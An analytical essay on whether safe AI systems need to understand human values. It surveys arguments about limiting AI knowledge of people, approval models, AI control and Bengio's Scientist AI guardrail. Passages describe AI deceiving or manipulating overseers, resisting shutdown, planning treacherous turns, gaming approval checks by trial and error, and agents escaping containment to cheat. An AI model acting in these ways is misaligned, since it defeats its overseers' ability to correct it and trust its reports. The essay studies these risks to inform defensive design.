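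Barnett seems to be right about the history, in that MIRI's writings present specification as a serious difficulty of its own. But better moral answers from more capable models won't settle whether the change makes alignment much easier, since both sides expect those answers. They disagree about whether anyone can use them to control what a system does. One participant in the debate objected that asking GPT-4 what is good is no better than phoning a stranger, which also takes only a very short instruction to specify. Others replied that a stranger on the phone is slow and doesn't know the circumstances of the decision, while a language model's grasp of values is already part of the system making the decision. That reply is strong only if developers can connect the model's grasp of values to its decisions, as Herd hopes to do by pointing at concepts a model has already learned.

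### How exact the caring has to be

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their position in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A page of its online supplement, *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, addresses the hope that an AI trained on human writing will pick up at least some concern for people. They think things would probably go wrong even if it did, because an AI has to care in precisely the right way.

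Yudkowsky and Soares argue that preferences affect each other. Many people want to preserve nature, but if they had the power, they might remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI with a mild wish to preserve humanity might similarly preserve an altered version that suits its other preferences better. Or it might care about "free people getting what they want" and grant every wish without safeguards, including someone's wish for everyone's destruction. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not forecasts. They also warn that an AI that acts nicely 95% of the time isn't therefore 95% nice, since it may have other reasons for acting nicely while its options are limited.

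Yudkowsky and Soares think that, with enough understanding of intelligence, people could eventually build an AI that knows what "do what we mean" involves and wants to do exactly that, without designers having to list every human value. But they call this a pipe dream with present methods, which shape a system only coarsely and indirectly. They also consider it less important than building an AI that lets people correct their mistakes, even when the correction greatly changes what the AI will do.

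This argument applies to superintelligences that can rearrange the world without anyone's help. If a planner with roughly good values designed a bus network, the network would be roughly good, and the council could fix the rest. Even for powerful systems, the range of acceptable motivations may be wider than Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. Carlsmith mainly asks that a system reliably refuse chances to seize power. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, he explains that the motive for refusing applies to the action itself, just as an honest person refuses to forge a signature whatever the forgery might achieve. The system doesn't have to share people's hopes for the distant future or have human-like reasons for refusing, as long as it refuses whenever it gets a dangerous opportunity.

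Carlsmith's version requires less understanding of values as well as less caring about them. A system could refuse to copy itself to another computer or to disable its monitoring without knowing much about human happiness. It is harder to see how it could refuse to manipulate people without some idea of what manipulation is.

### Can a mind judge without caring?

Philosophers have an older version of this dispute. Motivational internalists think nobody can sincerely judge an action to be right without being at least a little motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something other than the judgement, such as sympathy or a desire to be moral. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) describes the test case, the amoralist, who seems to make moral judgements but is completely unmoved by them. Externalists see no contradiction in such a person.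 Internalists usually say that the amoralist either hasn't mastered moral concepts or uses words like "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong.

Even if internalism is true, the inverted-commas reply shows that it gives little assurance that an AI that understands morality will care about it. An AI can predict very accurately what other people call wrong, which is the kind of value understanding that matters for a cap, and no internalist claims that such predictions motivate anybody. Internalists would just decline to call them moral judgements, which doesn't affect Bensinger's argument.

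The psychological evidence also supports this distinction, but less clearly than the title of the best-known paper suggests. Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser (2010), in *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*, gave 21 moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men. All three groups were more willing to kill one person to save five by flipping a switch than by pushing somebody off a footbridge, and the groups' answers didn't differ significantly. However, in 4 of the 11 dilemmas where a direct, personal harm would benefit others, the psychopathic offenders accepted the harm more often by 20 to 40 percentage points, and a study with more than 14 of them might have found a real difference there. The questions also took the form "Would you…?", which measures what people would do as much as what they think is right. *High levels of psychopathic traits alters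 moral choice but not moral judgment* (2013) measures the two separately and finds a difference only in choice.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass?* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. Psychopathy correlated at 0.16 with unusual decisions in dilemmas and at 0.10 with less developed moral reasoning, so it accounts for about 3% and 1% of the variation, respectively. Psychopathic people's moral judgement is therefore slightly unusual on average, but not nearly unusual enough to explain how some of them behave. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a survey of American online workers, which suggests that people with more psychopathic traits differ from others both in their understanding of what society considers wrong and in their personal standards.

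*Psychopaths and blame* describes an experiment in which offenders had to sort misdeeds into moral wrongs and mere breaches of convention. Intelligence explained 54% of the variance in their answers. According to the paper, this is unsurprising, since an intelligent person can pick up the pattern in how others use the words. That casts doubt on what correct answers show, and the doubt applies even better to language models, which learn moral words in much the same way. Psychopaths are a partial human precedent for Bensinger's genie, which understands values but doesn't care about them. They don't show how often an AI will be like this, because developers shape AIs very differently from how childhood shapes people.

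### What the argument leaves open

The argument shows that understanding values isn't sufficient for caring about them, so a system isn't safe merely because it knows what people want.

An AI still has to understand human values before it can care about them. A bus driver has to know about a dialysis clinic to decide to stop there for the patients' sake, even though a driver who knows about it may still drive past. In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky grants that a value obviously has to be in the AI somewhere before it can be among the AI's preferences. The exception to the orthogonality thesis supports the same conclusion. Human values are a complicated goal, and a system that can't represent them can't have them as its goal, however good its designers are at instilling goals.

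A system can behave well without caring about people, though. Design A, the transit planner whose knowledge is limited to networks and traffic, can follow a well-written rule without understanding whom it protects. Understanding is therefore necessary for a system to care about people, but some systems can do what their operators want without it. A defence of caps works only for tasks where good rules are enough.

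Understanding can also be useful in a system that doesn't care. The council could ask a second model which of the planner's proposals would strand somebody, and would benefit as long as the answers were truthful. A model that knew nothing about people couldn't do this checking. A reader suggested to Herd that the "AI scientist" proposed by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which would answer questions and have no goals of its own, could similarly check the plans of a more autonomous system for harm. Herd thought this would probably work, but doubted that the whole world would agree to build such systems instead of autonomous ones.

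To illustrate how much the loss might matter, suppose 100 cities use Design B, the planner with broad knowledge. In 15 of them it acts on its understanding and strands nobody, and in the other 85 it just pursues its score. Design A pursues the score in all 100 cities and strands 100 people in each, or 10,000 in total. If Design B also strands 100 people in each city where it pursues the score, it strands 8,500, so the cap leaves 1,500 more people stranded for no benefit.

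A cap can still be the better choice if a planner that understands people but doesn't care about them does more damage than an ignorant one, for instance by describing its plans in ways that hide the problem from the council. With these numbers, the two designs break even when Design B strands about 118 people in each of the 85 cities. If Design B acted on its understanding in only 1 city out of 100, they would break even at 101 people in each of the remaining cities. If it did so in 50, they would break even at 200.

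So people who think caring is very unlikely should expect to lose little from a knowledge cap, and even a small amount of extra harm from knowledgeable systems would justify it. Those who think understanding often leads to caring would need to expect much more harm before accepting a cap. With better rules, Design A would strand fewer people, and the cap would be more attractive to both groups.

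## The case for systems that know little about people

Limiting what a system knows about people is worth its drawbacks only if a planner that understands people would use that understanding to do extra harm. Ramana Kumar, then at the AI company DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then at MIRI, give several reasons to expect this in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019). Nearly all practical safety proposals at the time included models of humans, and Kumar and Garrabrant wanted more researchers to work on designs without them. They didn't consider their arguments decisive, and they listed the difficulties of their own proposal.

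### Why a good-looking plan might be bad

Their main example is a system that designs mass transit for a new city. Engineers first run it on data from an invented city, then on stranger invented data. Each time it returns a sensible-looking network, with arguments and statistics to support it. The engineers then have to decide whether to trust the system with the real city.

Kumar and Garrabrant would have more trust in a network-designing system if it contained no model of humans. A system that knows only about networks can't exploit the gap between what people approve and what they want. One that can predict its judges' reactions might produce a good network or a poor one that they like, and their approval won't show which. Similarly, a high exam mark is better evidence that a student understands a subject if they studied it rather than past papers.

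The size of the effect depends on how often bad plans pass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 100 plans are good and the council likes 90% of the good ones. If the planner knows little about people, the council also likes 10% of the bad plans. Now suppose the planner's knowledge of people raises that 10% to 60%.

| | Knows little about people | Knows people, plans no better | Knows people, plans much better |
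|---|---|---|---|
| Good plans out of 100 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Good plans that look good | 18 | 18 | 54 |
| Bad plans that look good | 8 | 48 | 24 |
| Chance that a good-looking plan is good | 69% | 27% | 69% |

When the planner knows little about people, the council likes 26 plans, of which 18 are good and 8 are bad. When the planner knows more about people but plans no better, the council likes 66, of which 18 are good and 48 are bad. The council gets a plan it likes sooner, but that plan is probably bad. Since bad plans pass six times as often, the planner's ratio of good plans to bad ones has to be six times as high for a plan the council likes to be as likely to be good as before. That means a rise from 1:4 to 3:2, so that 60% of the planner's plans are good instead of 20%.

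Broad knowledge might well improve the plans, since Design B can recognize a dialysis clinic and Design A can't. Tripling the share of good plans is a large assumption, but so is a sixfold rise in the pass rate of bad ones.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured something similar. They trained language models to win approval and counted how often people accepted wrong answers before and after the training. Evaluators had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, or ten minutes to check a computer program. On the stories, they accepted 41% of wrong answers before the training and 65% after it. When the training used a different source of feedback, the figures were 47% and 70%. On the programs, the figure rose from 30% to 48%. The models barely improved at the tasks. If bad transit plans became 1.6 times as likely to pass,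 about the increase in this experiment, the share of good plans would only have to rise from 20% to 29% to compensate.

However, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, published in ICLR Blogposts, Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll report serious faults in the experiment. The software cut the stories so short that in more than 85% of cases the model couldn't have worked out the answer, and the automated judge that scored the model during training wasn't given the story. A model trained this way can learn to be persuasive but not to be right. When Chandna and his colleagues repaired one of the three set-ups and used a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but the stories still cut short, accuracy stayed close to chance, so most of the gain came from letting the models read the story. The researchers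 didn't repeat the test with human evaluators, and they accept that training on people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them.

The repaired result shows that training for approval can also raise the share of right answers. When that share rises from 49% to 72%, the ratio of right answers to wrong ones becomes about 2.7 times as high. If people accepted right answers as often as before, approval would become a less reliable sign of a right answer only if they became more than about 2.7 times as likely to accept a wrong one.

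Rewarding persuasion alone has a worse effect. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) had models play the prosecutor in historical trials at London's Old Bailey. Each model had a fixed list of evidence and earned reward for moving a juror towards conviction. Against jurors who started out sceptical, the models invented about one claim per trial before training and more than six afterwards. The jurors were also AI models, so the result may not hold for people. Training made the models worse at recognizing claims they had invented, which suggests that some of the falsehoods were mistakes and not deliberate.

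In both studies, the models had learned from broad text before the extra training began. The added harm came from the reward, so neither study shows that a planner becomes misleading just by reading widely. Both do support the worry about training systems on people's judgements. Limiting what a planner reads wouldn't be enough to stop it from misleading people, because it could still learn from the council's ratings which mistakes go unnoticed. Its designers would also have to score its plans by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as simulated journey times.

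Kumar and Garrabrant accept that a milder form of the problem would remain even then. Engineers who reject a flawed plan will change the system and test it again, and over many rounds this favours systems whose flaws the tests miss. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this effect to be weaker because it operates only between versions of the system, not throughout a system's own search for a plan.

### What a bug can do with knowledge of people

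Designers may also make ordinary programming mistakes in the first very capable systems, even if their theory of alignment is sound. Kumar and Garrabrant think the worst outcomes are more likely if a system with such mistakes has learned about people, because those outcomes depend on information about what people value.

A simple example is a reversed sign, which makes a system seek what it should avoid. If this happened to Design A, it would make journeys as long as possible, and anyone who looked at the map would notice. The same mistake would do more harm in a planner that had learned an accurate measure of how much each person needs each stop, because the planner would use that measure to close the most needed stops first, starting with the one outside the dialysis clinic.

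Other mistakes might give a system a reason to get round its operators. It could look for holes in their security, hide its activity or talk them out of shutting it down. A good model of their psychology would make all of this easier by helping it predict what they will overlook and how they will respond. Kumar and Garrabrant think a system that models people is very close in design to one that manipulates them, so a small error could turn the first into the second.

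Accurate values can also be exploited if a system's security is poor. If a powerful system cares about patients, somebody who wants something from it can threaten to harm them. A system that cares only about solving puzzles gives a blackmailer much less leverage.

A cap doesn't make mistakes rarer, though, and it may make faulty instructions more common. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without modelling people. The council's staff would have to write the specification themselves, perhaps with help from other systems that know equally little about people. Design A would therefore probably receive more faulty instructions than Design B, but do less damage with some of them. The council can add a missing clause about footbridges after the first complaints, but it may never get the chance to correct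 a system that has learned to deceive it.

### Thoughts about people as a warning sign

By 2021, Garrabrant thought the best reason to avoid human models was one the 2019 essay had left out. If a system's job is physics, overseers who inspect its thinking can treat any thought about people as a warning sign. If its job involves people, the overseers have to decide whether its thoughts about people are honest or manipulative. Garrabrant guessed that 20 years of serious work might produce tools that can tell a very capable system's thoughts about physics from its thoughts about people. He saw no hope of tools that could tell its honest thoughts about people from its manipulative ones.

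Suppose inspectors find that part of the transit planner becomes active whenever it predicts how a particular councillor will react. In Design A, this is a reason to stop the system and find out how it learned about councillors. In Design B, this activity is normal, and the planner might be checking whether she would regard a closure as stranding people or working out which chart would keep her from asking about it.

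Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher at DeepMind who debated the question with Garrabrant, agreed that a system is harder to oversee when its work is close to manipulation. But he was much more optimistic than Garrabrant about what overseers could achieve. The two also agreed that a strict cap on what a system knows about people would rule out one form of oversight, in which overseers judge how the system reaches its answers as well as whether they are right, and reward sound methods. The system will learn a lot about how people think from those judgements. Shah suggested, with a made-up figure, that such feedback might multiply what a physics system learns about people by ten. It would make almost no difference for a sales system, which already learns so much about people from its work.

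Without that feedback, a system has to learn how to reason largely by itself, through something like artificial evolution. Garrabrant recognized that this could leave it with alien ways of thinking that people struggle to follow. Overseers of a capped system might therefore find it easier to see what it is thinking about but harder to see how it reaches its conclusions. He wasn't sure which danger was greater and wanted researchers to work on both.

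### STEM AI and the behaviorist genie

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a design called STEM AI. Its developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics, and inspect its internal workings to make sure it never reasons about anything else. Without detailed knowledge of people, the model should be much less able to deceive them. Modelling agents such as people may also make a model more like an agent itself, so leaving people out could make it easier to keep the model from pursuing goals of its own.

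Hubinger thinks safety would have to come from keeping the model's thinking within the permitted subjects, because he doesn't expect the training objective to make it safe. The best possible solver of STEM problems would probably have aims that conflict with people's, such as gathering resources to solve more problems. Restricting the model's thinking may not be enough either, because a model that thinks only about the permitted subjects could still build another model that thinks about other things. Developers would have to prevent the model from searching for ways to reach goals at all, or ensure that any such search ignores the wider consequences of its answers.

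A STEM AI might cure major illnesses, which would be reason enough for many people to build one. Kumar and Garrabrant are less sure how to put such a system to good use. Even if it mastered theorem proving or atomically precise manufacturing, somebody would still have to use those abilities to create a better future. Giving people access to a powerful system that doesn't contain their values won't obviously produce a future that fulfils those values.

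Hubinger points out that because a STEM AI's safety depends on never thinking about people, it can't help to align other AI systems with them. None of the other ten proposals has this limitation. Technology from a STEM AI could make it much easier for others to build advanced AI, without making that AI any more likely to be safe.

Yudkowsky's version limits how deeply a system models people. *Behaviorist genie*, an entry on the website Arbital, defines such a genie as an AI that doesn't model minds in more detail than an approved class of models allows. "Genie" means a system that carries out limited orders, and "behaviorist" refers to psychologists who avoided talking about what goes on inside the mind. A behaviorist planner might know that passengers abandon a bus that often runs late, without modeling what they feel while they wait.

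Arbital lists four problems that limiting a system's ability to model minds might ease. The system would be less able to deceive or manipulate its programmers. It would be less likely to simulate people in so much detail that the simulations could suffer, which Bostrom calls mind crime. It would be less able to improve itself, because the limit could also cover its model of its own mind. And it wouldn't model hostile superintelligences elsewhere in the universe. It could still understand materials and machines well enough to change the world. In 2021, Yudkowsky still wanted an AI that is better than people at engineering but worse than them at modelling and manipulating people, if that is possible.

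A system that knows little about people would be very hard to build. Designers would need a reliable way to recognize every attempt to model a person, including attempts to model something people have affected, such as a bus timetable. Arbital considers having people approve each new subject, but warns that a system might propose a new one every second. Reviewing all 86,400 a day would take 180 people, each working eight hours and spending a minute on each subject.

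In a comment on the entry, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said he would be shocked if people gave up so much usefulness for safety. He thought this would happen only in a very well-coordinated group or world, and only if every other reasonable approach had failed. He also argued that if a system becomes dangerous when it starts thinking about people, something is deeply wrong with it, and the fault will probably cause trouble some other way. This is a good reason not to run a system with a known fault of that kind. It is a weaker argument against limiting what a system knows about people as a precaution, because an undiscovered fault may do less harm in a system that knows little about its operators.

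### How long the ignorance would last

Even if its training text is filtered, a system can learn about people from the task itself. Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that it seems difficult to specify a transit network without modelling people at all, since people will use it. Design A's passenger counts show when each district goes to work and which stops fill up on Sunday mornings. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever designed it.

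Shah thinks of human modelling as a scale from 0 to 10, and expects a system's place on it to depend more on its task than on how it is trained. He would like developers to favour tasks such as physics and engineering over sales and marketing. This is a modest version of the case for a cap, and it doesn't require inventing a new kind of system.

Knowledge of people may also be hard to separate from ability. Kumar and Garrabrant note that developers may want to copy some human ways of thinking, which may come with information about what people prefer. Shah accepts that some scientific work needs no human model, citing the protein-structure program AlphaFold. But he would bet against training a system to reason well across all of science without one, because systems can learn reasoning so much more easily from people.

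If somebody did manage it, Shah would expect the result to be comparatively safe as long as it was only somewhat more capable than people. His main concern is a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well until it is strong enough to defeat its operators, and a system can't plan that successfully without a good idea of how they will respond. But he is much more frightened of a STEM system far beyond human level than of an equally capable one that people have overseen throughout its training. If the STEM system has goals, more resources will probably help it reach them, so it has a reason to study the outside world, including people. It might learn about them very quickly. It would then understand people without having been trained to help them, whereas an overseen system might have acquired a real aim of helping.

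Garrabrant didn't want to rely on such systems forever, because people will eventually have to get their values into the future. He hoped a capped system could first invent something that makes this easier, perhaps a way to scan brains so that computers could run copies of trusted people to work on the problem. Neither he nor Shah thought the plan was likely to succeed. Garrabrant wanted more research on it because the alternatives also looked bad to him. Shah thought that training systems under close human oversight was more than a hundred times as likely to work, and wouldn't have put resources into Garrabrant's plan.

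Delay also helps only if nobody else builds a more useful, uncapped system in the meantime. Shah thinks this would take very strong global coordination or a single developer so far ahead that it could hold its system back without being overtaken. That developer would then have to work out for itself how to use its lead, because a system without models of humans couldn't predict how governments or the public would react.

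## Broad knowledge with a restricted task

A planner can know about people and still be confined to planning. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued for this idea, which underlies Design B, in 2019. If he is right, developers don't have to choose between an ignorant system and an unrestricted one. In 2015, Drexler had worked out a way to limit the knowledge itself.

### From metered knowledge to bounded tasks

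Drexler's *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015) proposes starting with an AI system that can already build better AI systems. Developers have it rewrite a learning system to be as small as possible while still passing tests of how well it learns. Facts take up space, and developers can teach them later, so the smallest learner contains very few. It can't simply guess what is missing. For example, it couldn't derive the vocabulary of English from logic or mathematics.

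Developers then teach each copy of this nearly empty learner a single speciality and control all the information it receives. They can restart a specialist from a saved copy after each task so that it doesn't accumulate knowledge from its work. Drexler sketched a team of such specialists for engineering. One discusses the requirements with users, another turns them into a formal physical description, and the rest generate and test designs.

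For the transit planner, this would mean adding an interpreter to Design A. The interpreter would need knowledge of what the council means by "stranded", but the components that draw the routes would receive only the resulting specification. Drexler warned that it can be extraordinarily hard to judge how much a system could infer from everyday information about the world, and that safe specialist systems could be dangerous in combination.

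In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Drexler leaves restricting knowledge as an option, but he argues that some jobs need broad knowledge and that developers can keep a system to such a job by training it for that job. His main example is machine translation. Suppose a football report says that the visiting team parked the bus. A translator who knew only grammar and vocabulary would take this literally and miss that the team defended with nearly all its players. Drexler expected human-quality translation to require knowledge of people's motives, cultural references, sports and technical subjects. But however much a translation system knows, it only takes in a text and returns a text, which Drexler writes as string → string.

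Google's translation systems are an early, partial example. One network with 278 million parameters handled 12 language pairs and came reasonably close to the best networks built for a single pair. Sentences with the same meaning produced similar patterns inside the network whatever their language, which suggests that it had learned something about meaning as well as words. The developers set its task through the examples they chose and the way they scored the results, without a formal definition of translation.

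The string → string description is weak evidence that a task is well bounded, because a chatbot that writes malware also takes in text and returns text. Translation is well bounded mainly because the original leaves the translator little choice, so a translation that served some other purpose would usually score worse than a faithful one. But thousands of bus networks might satisfy the council equally well, so a planner with an aim of its own could choose one that served that aim without losing any score.

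Drexler expected broad knowledge to be harmless in itself for tasks as large as engineering urban transport, but he left open how many tasks resemble translation. He thought the same knowledge could create enormous risks in autonomous corporations that maximized profit without constraint.

### A model that predicts approval

Drexler also wanted to use broad knowledge to make other systems safer. He proposed training a model to predict which actions and events people approve of, and using it to check other systems' plans. It could learn from news, history, fiction, law, philosophy and sitcoms, since much of what people record is about what others did and whether they should have done it. Members of the public could then try to find difficult cases it gets wrong, and developers could train it on those.

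The approval model evaluates outcomes that another system has forecast, so it doesn't have to forecast them itself. Suppose the transit planner forecasts that closing the clinic stop would save most passengers 40 seconds and leave 30 patients a day with a long walk. The approval model can predict that people would object. It would catch many perverse plans this way, as long as the harm appears in the forecast. If the forecast omits that the last bus leaves before dialysis ends, the approval model can't take that into account.

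Drexler thought such a model would be more reliable at predicting whether people would be concerned about something than whether they would approve of it. When it predicts concern but its prediction of approval is uncertain, it can refer the question to a person. He suggested that the criteria might be fairly simple for self-driving cars but intractable for tasks with broad effects on human affairs. Transit planning is somewhere in between.

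This arrangement could even include a planner that has no understanding of human values. An approval model could check Design A's plans, provided that somebody gave it information about what is near each stop. The combined system would then include a good deal of value understanding.

Drexler reviewed his report in 2023, after the release of GPT-4. He judged that his prediction about approval models had come true, because language models can already predict what people would find acceptable. An AI that consulted one would learn that people don't want to be made happy by forced brain surgery. He added that most nightmare scenarios about AI involve felonies, so it would also be useful for an AI to consult the law.

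He had also wrongly expected specialized services to come from specialized systems. A single language model could provide many of them, and its general abilities made it easier to adapt to a particular job. He described the resulting focus on a task as flawed but bounded. Language models were also evidence that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. And because these models can imitate so many kinds of character, they could readily act out the worst kinds of agent, even without a rational reason to behave that way.

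### Two proposals from 2025

According to the website Keep the Future Human, Aguirre proposes banning systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence until someone can guarantee that they are secure. His limits on computing power would start at 10^27 operations to train a system and 10^20 operations per second to run one. When he wrote, no existing system had used that many operations in training.

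He would also make the developer of a system that was strong in all three properties, and the other companies responsible for it, liable for any harm it caused, even if they were not at fault. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could avoid these stricter rules by showing that a system was weak, narrow or passive.

How well a system can still understand human values under these rules depends on which property the developer gives up. A passive oracle can know as much about people as any chatbot. A narrow system can too, because Aguirre also defines narrowness by tasks. Designs A and B could therefore both qualify as narrow. In Keep the Future Human, Aguirre also favours composite systems, in which several components work together under human control and none comes close to general intelligence alone. A transit planner paired with an approval model could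 fit that description.

Yoshua Bengio's "Scientist AI", which Herd considered as a way of checking plans, would be intelligent and have broad knowledge, but it would have no goals and could do nothing except estimate probabilities. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that a dangerous agent needs intelligence, goals and "affordances", meaning the actions open to it, and that removing any one of these would prevent most ways of losing control of an AI. Aguirre would let a developer give up generality instead. That wouldn't suit Bengio and colleagues, who want Scientist AI to act as a guardrail that checks other systems' actions, and think a guardrail must be at least as capable as the system it checks.

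Scientist AI has two parts. A world model proposes theories that explain the available data, giving more weight to theories that are simple and fit the data well. An inference machine then answers questions by averaging over those theories:

P(Y | X, D) = Σ P(T | D) × P(Y | X, T)

Here D is the data, X is the question with its context, Y is a possible answer, and the sum runs over every theory T. Each theory's prediction counts in proportion to the theory's probability. No computer can add up all possible theories, so a neural network would learn to approximate the result. In principle, each question has only one correct probability, so the system can't choose an answer based on the answer's effect on the world. This gives the system the same advantage as translation, but only to the extent that the approximation is accurate.

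Averaging also helps with vague instructions. Suppose there is a 70% chance that "nobody should be stranded" means only that everyone should live near a stop, and a 30% chance that it also means everyone should be able to get home from the clinic. A plan puts a stop near every home, but the last bus leaves the clinic before dialysis ends. A system that settled on the likelier meaning would detect no breach. Scientist AI would calculate a 30% chance of a breach (0.7 × 0 + 0.3 × 1), and a guardrail set to block anything above 5% would stop the plan. That guardrail would also block many reasonable plans, since almost any change to a bus network leaves somebody stranded under some plausible reading.

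Scientist AI would still understand human values as well as its data allows, and it would also distinguish what people say from what is true. A language model predicts what people write, while Scientist AI would treat a written statement as evidence and allow that the statement might be mistaken or dishonest. It would assign separate probabilities to "Residents say the new timetable works for them" and "The new timetable works for residents."

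Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025, with $40 million from philanthropists, to build an AI of this kind. By July 2026 the organization had a formal safety case (a reasoned argument that a system is safe) for a non-agentic AI that watches other models, judges what they do and blocks them, according to Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026). In November 2026, Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* still described the honest AI as something researchers were building, so it is too early to judge the approach by a finished system's performance. Bengio and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that scale was one difficulty, since researchers had tried the method for weighing theories only in particular domains, on theories short enough for a fairly small network to generate.

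### Whether the restriction holds

Google's translation networks learned their knowledge and their task together, so an unrestricted version never existed. Developers now usually train a broad language model first and restrict it afterwards. Until they turn it into Design B, the model contains a great deal of knowledge about people and isn't confined to any task. Somebody could steal it, or the developer could use it for something else. If it has picked up bad motives, inspectors can't treat its thoughts about people as a warning sign, although they could with Design A.

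Scientist AI also has this problem. If a guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, developers have to build a very capable broad system before they can safely use an equally capable agent. Bengio and colleagues would make their first version by fine-tuning an existing frontier model. They want to train later versions from scratch, partly because a model trained to imitate people may also imitate their dishonesty.

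This objection is weaker if a broad model is already in use, because making a restricted copy of it to plan bus routes adds little danger. It is much stronger when a developer trains a model far more capable than any existing one in order to restrict it, because the developer is then creating the hazard to make the safe product.

The restriction may also be easy to remove. Fine-tuning takes less compute than pretraining, and so does undoing it with more fine-tuning. As Aguirre notes in Keep the Future Human, people can and generally do strip the safeguards from models that anyone can download. Doing this to Design B would recover a general model that understands people, whereas Design A would still be a traffic model and would need broad training to become anything more.

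Restrictions outside the model are harder for users to remove. If the planner runs on a server that accepts only maps and returns only route plans, a passenger can't retrain it to write press releases. The operator and anyone who steals the model still can.

Aguirre's rules partly deal with this. Under them, a system counts as passive only if it would have very little ability to act independently even after modest modification, and regulators should assume that people will remove any removable safeguard from a widely available model. His definition of a narrow system requires a fixed and limited set of tasks but doesn't mention modification. A broad model fine-tuned to plan transit might therefore count as narrow, even if a little more training would make it general again.

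### Why people turn tools into agents

A user can turn a tool into an agent without changing the model. Bengio and colleagues describe a program that repeatedly asks Scientist AI what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answer, and includes the results in the next question. Suppose the council's staff ask the transit planner every night which timetable change would shorten average waits the most. A program makes the change automatically and gives the planner the next day's figures. Each answer is only advice, but the system as a whole pursues shorter waits day after day, and nobody checks whether the changes are eliminating the hourly buses.

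Staff could create an agent this way without meaning to. After approving 200 good suggestions in a row, they may see little point in reading the next one. They could do the same with Design A, but the resulting agent would be less able to predict which changes the council will overlook.

In 2019, Drexler argued that general agents offer no compelling advantage over a collection of specialized services. One reader of his later review replied that services may suit the productive economy, but a person who wants more money would prefer an agent they can tell to earn it. Another thought that in a conflict, a single agent could respond faster than a group of services that have to coordinate. Others answered that armed forces want equipment they can test, and that a system that keeps modifying itself would fail any acceptance test. Drexler himself had come to expect people to build general agents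 despite his arguments.

They have since done so, with some of the results he feared. Bengio's *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (September 2026) describes recent incidents in which AI agents escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to avoid detection, and coordinated towards goals that nobody had given them, including cyber attacks. These incidents are a good reason to want systems without goals, but they also suggest that many developers and customers prefer systems that act.

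Bengio and colleagues would use another copy of Scientist AI to screen questions and answers, and withhold any answer whose estimated chance of causing harm is too high. They don't think technical measures will be enough without laws and international treaties. Restricting a broad model's tasks therefore depends on the people who run it in a way that restricting a model's knowledge doesn't, at least until somebody trains the model with limited knowledge further.

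### Approval is not the same as benefit

Even if nobody tampers with an approval model, it predicts what people approve of, which may not be good for them. Passengers might welcome lower fares without realizing that the operator is cutting fares by inspecting brakes less often. A full description of the plan would fix that mistake, but it wouldn't help if most residents approved of closing the stop outside a homeless shelter because they wanted the people there to leave. Drexler recognized that approval models would have to account for differences in what people want, and for people's disapproval of what others want, but he didn't say whose approval should count.

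Scientist AI could do better on the factual part of the question. It could estimate whether less frequent inspections will lead to more crashes, even if everyone in the city believes they won't. But data on crashes and journey times can't settle whether saving 500 passengers a minute each is worth an extra hour's wait for one patient. Bengio and colleagues accept that it seems impossible to formally state the difference between right and wrong without listing every case. Their guardrail would still need people to say what counts as harm and how much risk is acceptable.

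A planner can also search for the approval model's mistakes by trial and error, which doesn't require understanding people. Suppose the model passes 1% of bad plans. If the planner submits 300 variations of a bad plan, and each has an independent 1% chance of passing, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.99^300, or about 95%.

Drexler proposes using several different systems to criticize plans, and he thinks developers can readily prevent them from colluding. If a second model also passed 1% of bad plans, and its mistakes were unrelated to those of the first, only one bad plan in 10,000 would get past both. The chance of at least one success in 300 attempts would then fall to about 3%. But models that learned from much the same text are likely to share some mistakes, and if they shared all of them, the chance would still be 95%. Limiting the planner to ten attempts would cut the chance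 to about 10% even if the models shared all their mistakes.

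## Which narrow tasks need an understanding of values

A transit planner's work needs checking because nobody can write down everything the council wants from a bus network. People can fully specify some other jobs, and a system that does only one of those jobs loses little by knowing nothing about people.

### Where the specification is complete

The rules of Go determine who has won a finished game, and users of a Go program want only good play from it. In 2017 DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero, which learned by playing against itself, without using any games between people. It won 100 games to 0 against the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, so it evidently didn't need to learn how people play in order to play well.

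Theorem proving requires almost no understanding of human values. Mathematicians can state a theorem in a formal language and have a program such as Lean check every step of the proof, so the AI system that writes the proof doesn't need to understand why anyone cares about the result. The formal statement may still differ from what the mathematician meant. If she asks for a number with some property and forgets to exclude zero, the system may answer with zero. But she only has to check the statement once, and it is usually much shorter than the proof.

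Biologists can check AlphaFold's prediction of a protein's shape against the shape they measure in a laboratory, and the protein folds the same way whatever anyone wants. Values matter when somebody decides how to use the shape. AlphaFold can't distinguish a drug designer from a poisoner, so its developers have to control who uses it. A system that understood people might at least refuse poisoners who made their intentions obvious.

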